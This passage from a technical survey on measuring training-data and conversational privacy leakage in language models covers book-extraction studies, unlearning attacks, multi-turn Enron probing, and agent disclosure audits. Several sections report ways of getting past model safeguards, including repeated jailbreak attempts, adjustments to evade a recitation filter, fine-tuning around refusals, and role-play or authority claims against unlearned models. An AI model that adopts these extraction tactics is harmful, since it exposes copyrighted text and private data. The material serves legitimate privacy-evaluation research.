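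Of the words counted in the Murakami experiment, 76.6% lay only in runs of five to nine words, so a coverage of 48.5% does not mean that a model recited half a book. Runs of 50 words or more contained 5.6% of the counted words, equivalent to about 3% of an average book. Long runs covered much more of a few books, including 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 43.6% of *The Hunger Games* for GPT-4o. The longest runs in the study exceeded 460 words.

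Cooper accepts the long runs as genuine extraction but rejects the coverage figures. He objects to the five-word minimum and also argues that the summaries may supply much of the matching text. A summary gives the characters, the events, their order and some distinctive words. A capable model could arrange these into a phrase from the book without having memorised it, and removing exact five-word overlaps would not catch this. He notes that 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model had coverage between 20% and 51% but no run longer than 20 words.

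Liu and colleagues estimated chance matches by comparing each of 30 books with outputs that the models had written for unrelated books. The average coverage was 11.1%, well below their main results. This does not answer Cooper's objection, because the models wrote those outputs from summaries of the unrelated books, so the comparison can't measure how much a book's own summary helps. They also found almost no correlation between a summary's similarity to its excerpt and the longest run that the model produced. This is evidence that the summaries don't explain the long runs, but most of the coverage comes from short ones. Cooper's proposed control, which uses books the models have not seen, would measure the effect of the summaries directly.

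Meta released both the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 405B, so the researchers could compare the stages of training. The base model reached 92.0% coverage, with a run of up to 2,680 words. The chat version scored between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book, and fine-tuning it on Murakami raised this to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The doubts about short runs apply to all three coverage figures. Even so, the large increase after fine-tuning makes it unlikely that chat training had erased the books.

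In tests on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels caused about as much leakage as fine-tuning on Murakami's, while machine-written stories caused much less. Liu and colleagues think that text from a model's original training reactivates other text from the same source. Cooper suggests another possibility, that real literary prose makes a model better at writing like a novelist, which would raise the number of short matches. Even after fine-tuning on machine-written stories, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a 64-word run from Atwood's novel, and DeepSeek-V3.1 produced one of 90 words.

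Fine-tuning does not always increase leakage. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries. Patients' and doctors' names appeared in the inputs but not in the replies. They gave each model the 50 tokens before a name and the name's first letter. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 1B's correct completions rose from 25 to 91, but the number of different names stayed at 15. Correct completions fell from 83 to 48 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 90 to 70 for Gemma 3 12B. The hospital's records were private, so the original models were probably guessing common names. A tester who looked only at the fine-tuned models might have reported all their correct completions as leaks.

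### Training meant to remove data

Unlearning is further training that tries to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. As with chat models, a wrong answer or refusal does not prove the data is gone.

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning on Llama 3.2 3B in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, the research behind Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026). They taught the model facts about 200 invented authors, then used four unlearning methods to try to remove what it had learned about two of them, which they tested with 40 questions. A standard score compares the model's behaviour on these questions with that of a model that never saw the two authors, with 1 as the best result. Three of the methods scored above 0.91. A second model then rewrote the questions repeatedly, using devices such as role-play and claims of authority,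 and a judge scored how much of the true answer each reply revealed. These attacks succeeded in 72.8% to 84.3% of cases, compared with 87.5% before unlearning.

These rates may overstate how much the models retained. The paper's main example is a correct answer that the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone might guess from his surname. A human reviewer agreed with the judge on only seven of ten replies, and two of the disagreements were plausible but false answers that the judge had counted as leaks. Attacking a model that had never been trained on text about these authors would show how often such guesses count as successes.

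As in prefix tests, repeated sampling can expose data that one greedy answer misses. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured the expected score of the most revealing answer among k samples:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, Sₖ)]

Here each S is a score from 0 to 1 for how much an answer reveals. For almost every unlearning method tested, leakage rose sharply with the number of samples. The paper's own method, which repeatedly trains the model against its most revealing answers, kept leakage near zero on the invented authors even after 128 samples.

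One of their examples shows why a control is needed. A news article gave 669 as the new number of bus route 666. Models trained to forget the article still produced 669 at least once in 64 samples, but so did a model retrained without the article.

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested five unlearning methods and found that, in most models, questions requiring several steps of reasoning recovered more of the forgotten information than direct questions did. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning a language model on data that didn't contain the forgotten answers brought those answers back.

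### When to repeat a leakage test

A developer should repeat a leakage test after any training that changes the weights, including reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on apparently harmless data, and unlearning. After unlearning, the developer should test once immediately and again after the next round of training. Each test should use the same secrets, prompts and number of attempts, and should be run on both the new model and the unchanged one. Otherwise a higher leakage score may be due to a more aggressive test or luckier guesses.

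If customers can fine-tune the model, or anyone can download its weights, the developer cannot test every later version. The developer can get some warning of what those versions could reveal by fine-tuning a trial version on the kind of data customers are likely to use, then running the same leakage test on it.

The finished product also needs retesting after changes outside the model's weights. In the book experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro often returned an empty reply with a notice that it had stopped because of recitation. If Google relaxed the filter that causes these stops, users could receive text that the model was already producing.

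## Probing for memorised data over several turns

Most of the tests described so far send each prompt in a fresh conversation. In a longer conversation, the model's replies become part of its input, which could help a tester extract memorised text.

Suppose a user asks for the walking club's spring notice and the model reproduces its first two lines. When the user asks for more, those lines are in the input and work like the prefix in a prefix test, although the user never had to know them. Longer prefixes elicit more memorised text on average, so one correct reply can make the next more likely to be correct. Errors can also build up, because if the model invents the second line, it will continue from that line and may never reach Joan Tilley's number.

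The tester can also add context a little at a time, for example by naming the club in one message and the organiser of the outing in the next. A conversation gives the tester more attempts than a single prompt, but so would sending the same messages separately, so the tester has to compare the two to find out whether the conversation itself matters.

### Ten-turn conversations about Enron

Khaderi and colleagues made this comparison with three base models, GPT-J-6B, Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B, whose training data included the Enron emails. The targets were the 168,202 email addresses and 23,878 phone numbers in those emails. Each conversation had ten turns, which the model received as plain text with the labels "User" and "Assistant". The first message was the first twelve words of a real Enron email, which came from the email's header and contained 3.9 real addresses on average. The other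 nine messages were fixed phrases, such as "Please call me at" and "My office number at Enron is".

The researchers tested the model with full history, where it saw all the earlier turns, and with the history cleared, where it saw only the current message and the conversation amounted to ten separate prompts. They also tested it with and without retrieval, which gave the model the two of 200,000 Wikipedia passages that best matched the current message. They had checked that the Wikipedia text contained none of the target addresses or numbers, so retrieval could not supply the model with an answer.

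Khaderi and colleagues included retrieval because they wanted to know whether its protection against leakage lasts through a conversation. Zeng and colleagues had found that retrieval greatly reduced leakage from single prompts. In one attack, adding Wikipedia passages cut the number of private email addresses extracted from 245 to 2.

### Counting only new disclosures

In a conversation, a model can repeat an address that the tester typed earlier, or give the same address at several turns. The researchers therefore counted a contact detail only if it exactly matched a real one, no earlier reply in the conversation had contained it, and it was absent from the model's current input. In symbols, the set of leaks at turn t is

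Lₜ = Oₜ − (O₁ ∪ … ∪ Oₜ₋₁) − Iₜ

Here Oₜ is the set of real contact details in the reply at turn t, and Iₜ is the set in the input at that turn. The input includes the current message, any history still in the model's context and any retrieved passages. The score for a conversation is the total number of leaks over its ten turns. The example below applies the rule with full history.

| Turn | Event | Counted as a leak? |
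|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tester's message contains jane.doe@company.com, and the model repeats it | No, it was in the input |
| 2 | The model gives jake.doe@company.com, a real address that nobody has mentioned | Yes |
| 5 | The model gives Jake's address again | No, an earlier reply contained it |
| 7 | The model gives a real phone number for the first time | Yes |
| 9 | The model gives a phone number that belongs to nobody in the emails | No, it is not a real one |

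This conversation scores 2. A tester who counted every real contact detail in the replies would have scored it 4.

In the main experiment, the rule against counting details already in the input removed 53.1% of the matches for GPT-J-6B, 35.9% for Pythia-6.9B and 28.7% for Pythia-12B. Nearly all the removed matches were addresses from the tester's first message. Without this rule, the researchers would have reported more than twice as much leakage from GPT-J-6B.

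The rule treats the two history policies slightly differently. With full history, the addresses in the first message stay in the input and never count. With the history cleared, they leave the input after the first turn, so they can count if the model produces them later. The researchers repeated the count excluding all addresses from the first message, and their main conclusions held.

### Keeping or clearing the history

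The researchers ran 200 conversations for each combination of settings and repeated them with three sets of random numbers. The table gives the average number of leaks per conversation. In the "one turn kept" column, the model received only the current message and the turn before it.

| Model | Retrieval | History cleared | One turn kept | Full history | Full history ÷ cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
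| GPT-J-6B | On | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 4.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | On | 0.29 | 1.20 | 1.09 | 3.8 |
| Pythia-12B | On | 0.33 | 1.45 | 1.16 | 3.6 |
| GPT-J-6B | Off | 0.51 | 1.41 | 0.91 | 1.8 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Off | 1.68 | 2.40 | 1.77 | 1.05 |
| Pythia-12B | Off | 1.87 | 2.72 | 1.57 | 0.84 |

Retrieval reduced leakage in every model, as Zeng and colleagues had found for single prompts. The reduction was 74% to 83% when the history was cleared, but only 26% to 38% when the full history was included. A tester who sent the ten messages separately would have greatly overestimated how much retrieval protects people in a real conversation.

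With retrieval on, keeping the full history raised leakage by a factor of 3.6 to 4.9. Keeping just one turn produced the whole increase, and keeping two, three or five gave similar results. Shortening the history to the last few turns would therefore barely have reduced leakage. Clearing all history removed 72% to 79% of the leakage, but a chatbot with no history cannot answer follow-up questions.

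It is surprising that one turn is enough, because the Enron header from the first message is no longer in the input from the third turn onwards. The model's replies may carry the context forward. If the second reply reads like an Enron email, the third message follows that text, and the model continues in the same style. With the history cleared, the input consists of two encyclopedia passages and a phrase such as "My email address is", which do little to prompt the model to write as an Enron employee.

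The results without retrieval are less consistent. Full history clearly raised leakage in GPT-J-6B, made little difference in Pythia-6.9B and lowered it in Pythia-12B. The drop in Pythia-12B is partly due to the counting rule, which excludes the first message's addresses because full history keeps them in the input. When the researchers also counted details that were in the input, the ratio rose from 0.84 to about 1.1. All three models leaked most when they had exactly one earlier turn in the input, which a comparison of only full and cleared history doesn't show.

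Two of the fixed phrases mention Enron by name, and these drew many leaks from the Pythia models even with no history. This was clearest when the researchers repeated the experiment with greedy decoding. With neither history nor retrieval, every conversation contained the same replies from the second turn onwards. Pythia-12B averaged 3.40 leaks per conversation, but three of these were the same contact details in all 200 conversations.

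Average leakage can be high even when only a few people are at risk, so a tester should also count distinct secrets. With retrieval and ordinary sampling, the three models leaked 107, 164 and 189 different contact details across 200 conversations with full history, compared with 24, 50 and 62 with the history cleared, so the effect of history was not due to a few repeated items.

### Other explanations for the effect

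Retrieval might reduce leakage because the passages are relevant to the message, or just because they add text to the input. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the retrieved passages with two random ones from the same collection. With the history cleared, random passages produced 91%, 96% and 99.5% of the reduction in the three models, so almost any text would apparently have worked about as well. With full history, random passages produced 47% to 78% of the reduction, but these estimates are too noisy to show whether relevance mattered.

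Full history still raised leakage 3.6 to 4.8 times when the input contained random passages, so its effect did not depend on relevant passages either.

Guessing is a more serious concern, because a longer history gives the model more names to build addresses from. With retrieval, 42% to 54% of the addresses leaked under full history could be assembled from words in the input or the reply, compared with 23% to 37% when the history was cleared. After the researchers removed all of these addresses, full history still raised leakage by a factor of 3.6 to 4.4.

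The model may have guessed some of the remaining addresses rather than memorised them. With retrieval and full history, 82% to 87% of the leaked addresses ended in "enron.com", and 93% to 98% of the leaked phone numbers had Houston's area code, 713. A model that has learned these patterns has less to guess. Still, the model did much better than the simple guessing methods that the researchers used for comparison.

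A long history might also degrade the model's writing and make it produce a jumble of names and numbers, some of which happen to be real. To test this, the researchers continued 50 conversations from each setting with ten neutral questions. They measured the log-perplexity per token of the answers, which is lower when the text is more predictable to the model. With retrieval, Pythia-6.9B scored 3.18 bits after a full history and 1.77 after a cleared one, and Pythia-12B scored 2.81 and 1.70. The full history made both models' answers much less predictable, so degraded writing may explain part of the increase in leakage.

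GPT-J-6B scored 1.82 bits with full history and 1.99 without it, a difference that chance could explain. Yet this model had the largest increase in leakage with retrieval, so degraded writing is unlikely to be the main cause of that increase. The measure is only a rough check, since predictable text can still be bad.

### Messages that build on earlier turns

The fixed phrases did not depend on the model's replies. In another version, the researchers added up to three words from the model's last reply to each phrase. With retrieval and full history, this lowered leakage to 0.43, 0.41 and 0.55 items per conversation in the three models. The added words probably broke up phrases that had worked well because they resembled real emails. An adaptive probe that chose each message intelligently might do better, but the researchers did not test one.

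The researchers also tried three scripts that set up a context for later requests. In the first, they named an Enron employee and asked for that person's details over several turns. In the second, they showed an invented staff record and asked for more in the same format. In the third, they began by asking for an employee directory. Without retrieval, the first script produced 0.36 to 0.45 leaked items per conversation, while the directory script produced 0.89 to 2.88. Most of the addresses from the first two scripts (78% to 95% with retrieval) could be assembled from visible words, so they are poor evidence of recall. Retrieval did not clearly increase leakage for any script.

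All these results come from scripted messages, contact details from one company and three base models with the same training data. The document store contained none of the secrets, unlike the store behind a typical company assistant. The effects may therefore be much larger or smaller in a commercial product. The evidence that the history policy matters is stronger, because full history increased leakage in every model and every repetition when retrieval was on.

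### Asking commercial models to continue a book

Researchers have also used conversations to extract long passages from commercial chat models. In a study that appeared in January 2026, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract thirteen books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised heavily.

The tester first gave the model part of a book's opening, usually part of its first sentence or two, and asked for an exact continuation. The tester went on only if the reply reproduced at least 60% of the rest of that opening in one unbroken run of words. The tester then repeatedly asked the model to continue until it refused, it announced the end of the book, or the number of requests reached a limit. The tester supplied no other text from the book.

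The table shows the best run for the first Harry Potter book. Near-verbatim recall here counts only matching blocks of at least 100 words, and the cost covers only the requests to continue.

| Model | Safeguards bypassed for the first reply? | Requests to continue | Cost | Longest block (words) | Near-verbatim recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 480 | $119.97 | 6,658 | 95.8% |
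| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 171 | $2.44 | 9,070 | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | No | 52 | $8.16 | 6,337 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 31 | $1.37 | 821 | 4.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the plain request. The researchers had to bypass the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which took 258 attempts, and GPT-4.1, which took 5,179. They also had to adjust their requests and settings for Gemini to stop its filter against reciting copyrighted text from blocking later replies.

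GPT-4.1 scored low mainly because of refusals. It reproduced about 3,200 words and then stopped at the end of the first chapter. The researchers extracted more text when they started again from the first sentence of each chapter and retried after refusals. The model sometimes refused a request and later accepted the same one, so a tester who stops at the first refusal may greatly underestimate how much the model has memorised.

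Harry Potter was also unusually easy to extract. For most of the books in copyright, most runs recovered 10% or less. Typically, a model reproduced some of the first chapter and then diverged from the original. GPT-4.1's continuation of *A Game of Thrones* had a recall of zero, although it retold the opening scene with the right characters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered more than 94% of four books, including George Orwell's *1984*.

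As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training. None of the models continued its opening correctly, so the researchers stopped there and never measured what repeated requests would produce for an unseen book. This gap matters little for the main result, because a model is extremely unlikely to produce thousands of words of a particular novel by chance.

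Ahmed and colleagues warn against using these scores to rank the models. They used different settings for each model, chosen to extract as much text as possible, and most scores come from a single run. Even within one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changing the settings had a large effect on how much of the Harry Potter book it produced.

The results show that someone who has only the first sentence of a book can sometimes get nearly all the rest. The method depends on conversation history, since a request to continue is useless if the model cannot see the preceding text. But the researchers did not send comparable requests in separate conversations, so their results cannot establish that a conversation makes any particular passage easier to extract.

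### Giving the model hints between attempts

*RECAP* (Duarte, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a second model to give the tested model feedback on its replies, whereas Ahmed and colleagues never told a model whether its last reply was correct. The tested model first received a summary of a passage, its opening sentence and some other details, and tried to reproduce the passage. The second model compared the attempt with the original and described what was missing or wrong, without quoting the original. The tested model then tried again, for up to five rounds. The procedure also included a step for getting past refusals.

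The researchers scored each attempt with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Across four models, feedback raised the average score for copyrighted books from 0.366 to 0.460. On DeepSeek-V3, where the researchers examined the rounds separately, the scores for almost half of the passages did not improve, and nearly all of the improvement in the others came in the first round.

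These scores are hard to interpret because the summary and the hints describe the passage. The objection to plot summaries in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* applies even more strongly to hints based on a comparison with the original. The feedback method also had more attempts than the methods it was compared with, which could explain some of the gain.

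Longer matches give better evidence of memorisation. Duarte and colleagues also counted 40-token passages that the model reproduced with at most five wrong tokens. Claude 3.7 produced about 3,000 of these from the first Harry Potter book with feedback, but only 75 with the best of the other methods. For five books published after the models' training, no model produced more than one such passage per book, so the hints alone are unlikely to explain the 3,000 passages.

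Feedback of this kind helps testers find out what a model has memorised, but it is weaker evidence of what a stranger could extract. The second model needs the original text to write its hints, so a person trying to recover an unknown letter or phone number could not use the method.

### Newer evidence on commercial models

Ahmed and colleagues ran their tests between mid-August and mid-September 2025, on versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025. They told the four companies about the results in September. When they checked again in December, the method still worked on some of the systems. These results may not apply to newer products.

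In March 2026, Liu and colleagues wrote that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 refuse to produce long exact excerpts from copyrighted books when someone asks directly. This seems to conflict with Gemini's behaviour in the earlier tests. The wording of the requests may explain the difference, or Google may have changed the system in between.

Liu and colleagues used fine-tuning to get around the refusals. The result was less like a copy of a book, because the matching fragments came from many outputs and a reader would need the original to put them in order. Cooper estimates that the outputs from GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500 for 81 books, or roughly $140 per book. Extracting the Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a similar amount but produced a nearly complete text in the right order.

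The newest figures come from September court filings in the *New York Times* case, reported in *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ordinary ChatGPT conversations and found 24 cases of word-for-word copying, a rate of 0.00012%. Experts for the news organisations found similarly low rates, and the longest passages were only 29 and 43 words. In deliberate tests with more than 250 million prompts, the news organisations' experts obtained partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of the works in the case, and on average less than 4.4% of each.

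These rates are compatible with the extraction of whole novels, because few users ask a chatbot hundreds of times to continue a book, and Ahmed and colleagues chose books that models were likely to have memorised. Most news articles have far fewer copies online than Harry Potter. The search of conversations also covered only the works in the lawsuit, so it cannot be used to estimate how often ChatGPT gives out someone's phone number.

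## Probing for information supplied in the conversation

Testers know the model has access to a secret when they have put it in the context themselves, but it is harder to judge whether a disclosure was wrong. The pharmacy's assistant, for example, needs the neighbour's diagnosis to do its job, and some callers are entitled to hear it.

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that the norms of a setting decide whether a disclosure is proper. It describes each flow of information by five features: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared, such as in confidence. If a hospital doctor rings the pharmacy before an operation to check the neighbour's medicines, the assistant may tell her that he takes insulin for diabetes, but it may not tell the woman next door if she rings.

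A detector that searches for the word "diabetes" finds it in both replies, so it cannot distinguish the proper one from the leak. It also misses leaks that do not contain the word. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (September 2026) counts paraphrases, inferences, confirmations, denials and selective edits to a document as possible disclosures. If the woman next door asks whether the parcel is her neighbour's insulin, the assistant leaks the diagnosis whether it answers "yes" or refuses with "I can't discuss his diabetes".

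The detector therefore has to read each reply together with the question and apply the rule about who may receive which information. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for assistants shared by several coworkers, gives each piece of information two labels, one for whether it suits the task and one for which users may have it. For example, the reason for a coworker's sick leave might help an assistant plan a rota but be open only to the manager.

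### An agent, a probe and an auditor

*Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025) describes a test with three models in separate roles. The first is an agent, a model that carries out a task on someone's behalf, which receives a task, an invented person's private profile, and a rule that marks each item as appropriate or inappropriate to disclose. In one scenario, the agent works for a hospital and must answer an insurer's questions about a claim without revealing the patient's family medical history or mental health. In the other, it must arrange a job interview from a candidate's calendar without revealing confidential meetings or interviews with other employers. The agent's conversation history keeps the last five exchanges word for word and summarises older ones, with an instruction to leave forbidden items out of the summary.

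An adaptive probe plays the insurer or the interviewer and is given the scenario but not the profile. Before each message, it writes a note on strategy, then turns the note into a polite message that fits the task. A planning version of the probe sets three to six intermediate goals and revises them after each reply. A reactive version chooses only what to try next.

The auditor knows the secret and checks the conversation after every turn for two kinds of leak. An explicit leak states the secret. An inferred leak gives enough clues to work it out. To detect inferred leaks, the probe guesses the secret 20 times from slightly altered copies of the conversation, and the auditor reports a leak if

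share of guesses that agree ≥ δ, and the agreed guess is correct

where δ is a threshold such as 0.9.

In each scenario, the researchers ran conversations of up to 100 turns about each of 20 people. They used Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model, in all three roles except when they were varying the model. They tried two earlier attacks for comparison. The table shows the share of people whose secret leaked explicitly.

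| Secret | Earlier single-turn attack | Earlier multi-turn attack | Adaptive probe, two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family medical history | 15% | 55% | 65% and 75% |
| Confidential meetings | 0% | 0% | 35% and 45% |
| Other job interviews | 0% | 0% | 55% and 55% |

The highest figure, 75%, comes from the reactive probe (15 of 20 people). With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%. The row for confidential meetings is the least certain because the paper gives conflicting figures for it.

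The single-turn attack had 100 attempts per person, so the adaptive probe did not do better simply because it sent more messages. But the attacks differ in both method and length, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. The earlier multi-turn attack extracted nothing from the interview scheduler, so a long conversation alone was not enough. A fairer control would use the same probe but send each message to a fresh copy of the agent.

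When the other party simply cooperated, the agent usually finished its task within two to five turns and leaked nothing, so a developer who tested only ordinary use would have approved it.

The planning probe extracted more from the same agent when it used a larger model. It obtained the family history of 11 people (55%) with an 8-billion-weight model, 13 (65%) with the usual 32-billion-weight model and 18 (90%) with a 70-billion-weight model. Chance could easily explain the gap between 11 and 13, but probably not the gap between 11 and 18. The leak rate therefore depends on the probe as well as the agent, and an agent that passes a test now may fail against a stronger probe later.

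Human readers found no false alarms among the explicit leaks the auditor reported. The auditor missed one family-history leak for each version of the probe.

### Leaks by inference

Das and colleagues tested whether probes could infer patients' mental health. The planning probe made a confident, correct guess for 70% of patients, and the reactive probe did so for 60%. In one conversation, the agent mentioned a prescription for sertraline, an antidepressant, and the probe inferred that the patient had depression.

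Depression is common, so some of these guesses could have been right without any leak. The probe also guessed wrong about every patient who had no mental health condition, because it treated general talk about such conditions as hints. The auditor ignores wrong guesses, but a real insurer couldn't tell them from right ones.

To measure what the conversation contributed, Das and colleagues compared the probe's belief in the true condition before the conversation with its belief after each turn. In conversations that leaked, the average belief was above its starting level at most turns, which suggests that the agent had given away real evidence. A more direct check would be to score the guesses the probe makes before the first message and report the difference.

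Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, looked for inferred leaks among agents working together and confirmed none. The agents who should not have the secret only read what reached them and did not steer the conversation. A judge flagged 550 of 179,098 cases because the secret seemed recoverable from text that did not state it. The researchers read all 550 and rejected them. Most contained no evidence of the true value, and 60 were explicit leaks because they stated it. Inferred leaks may be rare when no agent is trying to extract the secret.

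### Ordinary follow-up questions

A model can reveal a secret in conversation even if nobody is trying to extract it. In *Say Something Else*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) had models draft replies for users who had told them more than the recipient should learn. For example, one user needs to ask her current boss for time off and tells the model it is for a second-round job interview. Another model played the recipient and asked two natural follow-up questions, without being told to probe for secrets. The researchers then had a model guess the secrets, once from the first reply alone and once from the whole exchange.

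The study used 792 scenarios and seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With no special instructions about privacy, the share of secrets guessed exactly was 6.2 percentage points higher after the follow-ups. It rose by 8.3 points when the model was told to leave the secret out, and by 11.8 when it was told to be vague. A vague answer invites another question, and the models tended to give answers closer to the truth when they got one. The rise was smallest, at 3.9 points, when the model gave an invented reason.

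Xiao and colleagues argue that single-message tests are therefore misleading about which strategy is best. Their results only partly support this. Leaving the secret out still gave the lowest leakage score after the follow-ups in all seven models. Inventing a reason came first on average on a combined score that also rewards usefulness, but it requires the assistant to lie to the recipient.

### Repeating a user's own number

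*PrivDrift* (Maldonado Romero, September 2026) tested whether a model would repeat a secret after the conversation had moved on to other subjects. In each of 1,000 dialogues, the user's first message contained an invented phone number, email address, US social security number or credit card number. The request for the secret came either immediately afterwards or after two to six turns of unrelated tasks. Each model received three versions of the request, in separate copies of the dialogue: one plain, one giving a reason and one urgent. A dialogue counted as leaking if the model revealed the secret in response to any of the three.

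| | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues with at least one leak | 47.7% | 38.7% | 54.6% |
| Replies that gave an email address | 78.24% | 57.11% | 81.13% |
| Replies that gave a phone number | 70.89% | 46.13% | 57.24% |
| Replies that gave a social security number | 0.14% | 1.11% | 5.97% |
| Replies that gave a card number | 0.00% | 0.39% | 4.01% |

The overall rates are of little use without the breakdown by type of secret, because they depend on how many dialogues contain each type. For example, all three models would have looked safe if the benchmark had contained only card numbers.

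Making the request urgent had no consistent effect on leakage. GPT-OSS-120B revealed the secret in 39.3% of replies to the plain request and 32.9% of replies to the urgent one, while Qwen3-VL-235B went from 38.7% to 40.6%. Unrelated turns did not reliably reduce leakage either, as the rates dipped at about three turns and then rose again.

There was little reason to expect a fall, because even the dialogues with six unrelated turns averaged only 568 words. These models can easily process that much text, so the secret was still in the input.

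Most of these replies are probably not leaks. Someone who gives a chatbot her phone number for a form and later asks what number she gave expects an answer. That answer tells her nothing new and stays within the conversation. If so, the near-zero rates for card and social security numbers could even reflect a fault, because the models are refusing to repeat what users have just typed.

Maldonado Romero is concerned with leaks that could occur if a second person takes over a shared session, or if a web page that the assistant reads contains an instruction to reveal the number. But the requests in the test arrive as the next message in the same conversation, with no sign that a different person is typing. The results measure how readily a model repeats a secret, which is necessary for a leak in a shared session but is not itself a leak.

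To settle the matter, the test would need to specify who is asking and give the model information that identifies them. The same request could come once from the original user and once from a colleague logged in under her own name. A good assistant would answer the user and refuse the colleague, so the tester would count both disclosures to the colleague and refusals to the user as errors. For the web page, the tester would check whether the number reached an outsider, for instance in an email that the assistant sent. If the application gives the model no information about who is typing, even a cautious model cannot distinguish the two people, and the remedy is to clear the history when the user changes.

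### Agents talking to agents

The other party in a conversation is increasingly another person's agent. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, October 2026) tested pairs of agents that each had an invented person's profile. One agent contacts the other for a task such as applying for a loan or consulting a psychiatrist. In one dialogue, a man's agent was seeking a loan for his adoption costs. It gave five details the lender needed, and also mentioned his sobriety.

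The profiles contain 147 details on average. For each task, GPT-5 had labelled which details were appropriate to share. With ten profiles, nine possible partners for each and 49 tasks, there are 4,410 combinations. The researchers calculated two scores for each conversation:

completeness = necessary details shared / necessary details

leakage rate = inappropriate details shared / inappropriate details

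Models that shared more of what the task required generally also leaked more. Over six turns, Qwen3-4B-Thinking averaged 40.5% completeness and 4.0% leakage, while Llama 3.1 8B averaged 25.7% and 0.9%. None of the seven models combined high completeness with low leakage. Llama may therefore have leaked little mainly because it shared little information overall.

Because the profiles are long, even these small rates can mean several improper disclosures in one conversation. If 100 of a person's details were inappropriate for a task, a 4% rate would mean four such disclosures. The main score also excludes hints and inferences, because it counts a detail only if the agent states all of it.

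In *MAGPIE*, agents negotiate while holding private information that directly affects the outcome. The original version (Juneja, Albalak and colleagues, June 2025) has 158 tasks for groups of two to four agents. In one task, research teams divide a limited supply of computer chips, and an agent reveals that its team could manage with fewer if people worked overtime. Every agent was told which of its facts were private and the penalty for revealing them. The table compares a single direct question with group conversations of up to ten rounds.

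| Model | One direct question | Conversation without questions about others' data | Conversation with such questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.7% | 16.0% | 59.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.6% | 27.4% | 50.5% |
| Mistral Large | 31.4% | 22.7% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 82.5% | 28.8% | 60.0% |

GPT-4o leaked far less often than Llama 3 70B when asked directly, but the two leaked equally often when agents questioned each other. The conversation raised GPT-4o's rate tenfold and lowered Llama 3 70B's, so no fixed factor converts single-turn scores into multi-turn ones.

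Juneja and colleagues describe these conversations as non-adversarial, but in the condition with questions, the instructions offered agents extra points for extracting the others' figures. The last column therefore shows leakage when agents have a reason to pry. The test counted a leak only if the exact private value appeared in the dialogue, so the true rates are probably higher.

The second version of *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, October 2025) has 200 tasks for three to seven agents. GPT-5 read each conversation and judged whether an agent had revealed each private item fully, partly or not at all. In a partial disclosure, an agent might hide that a chairman expects a personal donation but reveal that the project would help his finances. The table gives the share of private items revealed.

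| Model | Partly, told what to protect | Fully, told what to protect | Total, told what to protect | Total, not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.0% | 5.0% | 25.0% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 21.5% | 10.1% | 31.6% | 35.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22.0% | 10.5% | 32.5% | 39.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.5% | 10.2% | 50.7% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4 | 48.0% | 8.0% | 56.0% | 61.4% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.1% as GPT-5's rate under explicit instructions, but its results give that figure for runs without them. Most of the leaks were partial, and a search for exact values would have missed many of them. Whether a partial leak does harm depends on the secret. For example, a rival in a negotiation who learns that someone is short of time may not need to know the exact deadline.

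The researchers designed the tasks so that agents struggle to reach agreement if they withhold everything. In the June tests, groups that leaked no more than 10% of their private information reached agreement only 10.8% of the time. Neither version therefore measures how often agents leak in routine errands.

Adding agents increases the number that could receive a secret. Ogundoyin and Ikram ran the same 485 scenarios with groups of two to ten agents, arranged in different ways. The share of scenarios with at least one improper disclosure stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%. But in the larger groups, the secret reached an agent outside the original pair in 34.4% to 52.2% of scenarios. A tester who recorded only whether a leak occurred would have seen almost no difference between the arrangements.

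### Early and late peaks

These studies disagree about when leaks happen.

| Study | Who sends the messages | What the figure for each turn measures | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues, planning probe | A probe that works up to the secret | Average risk per turn so far | Turns 10 to 20 |
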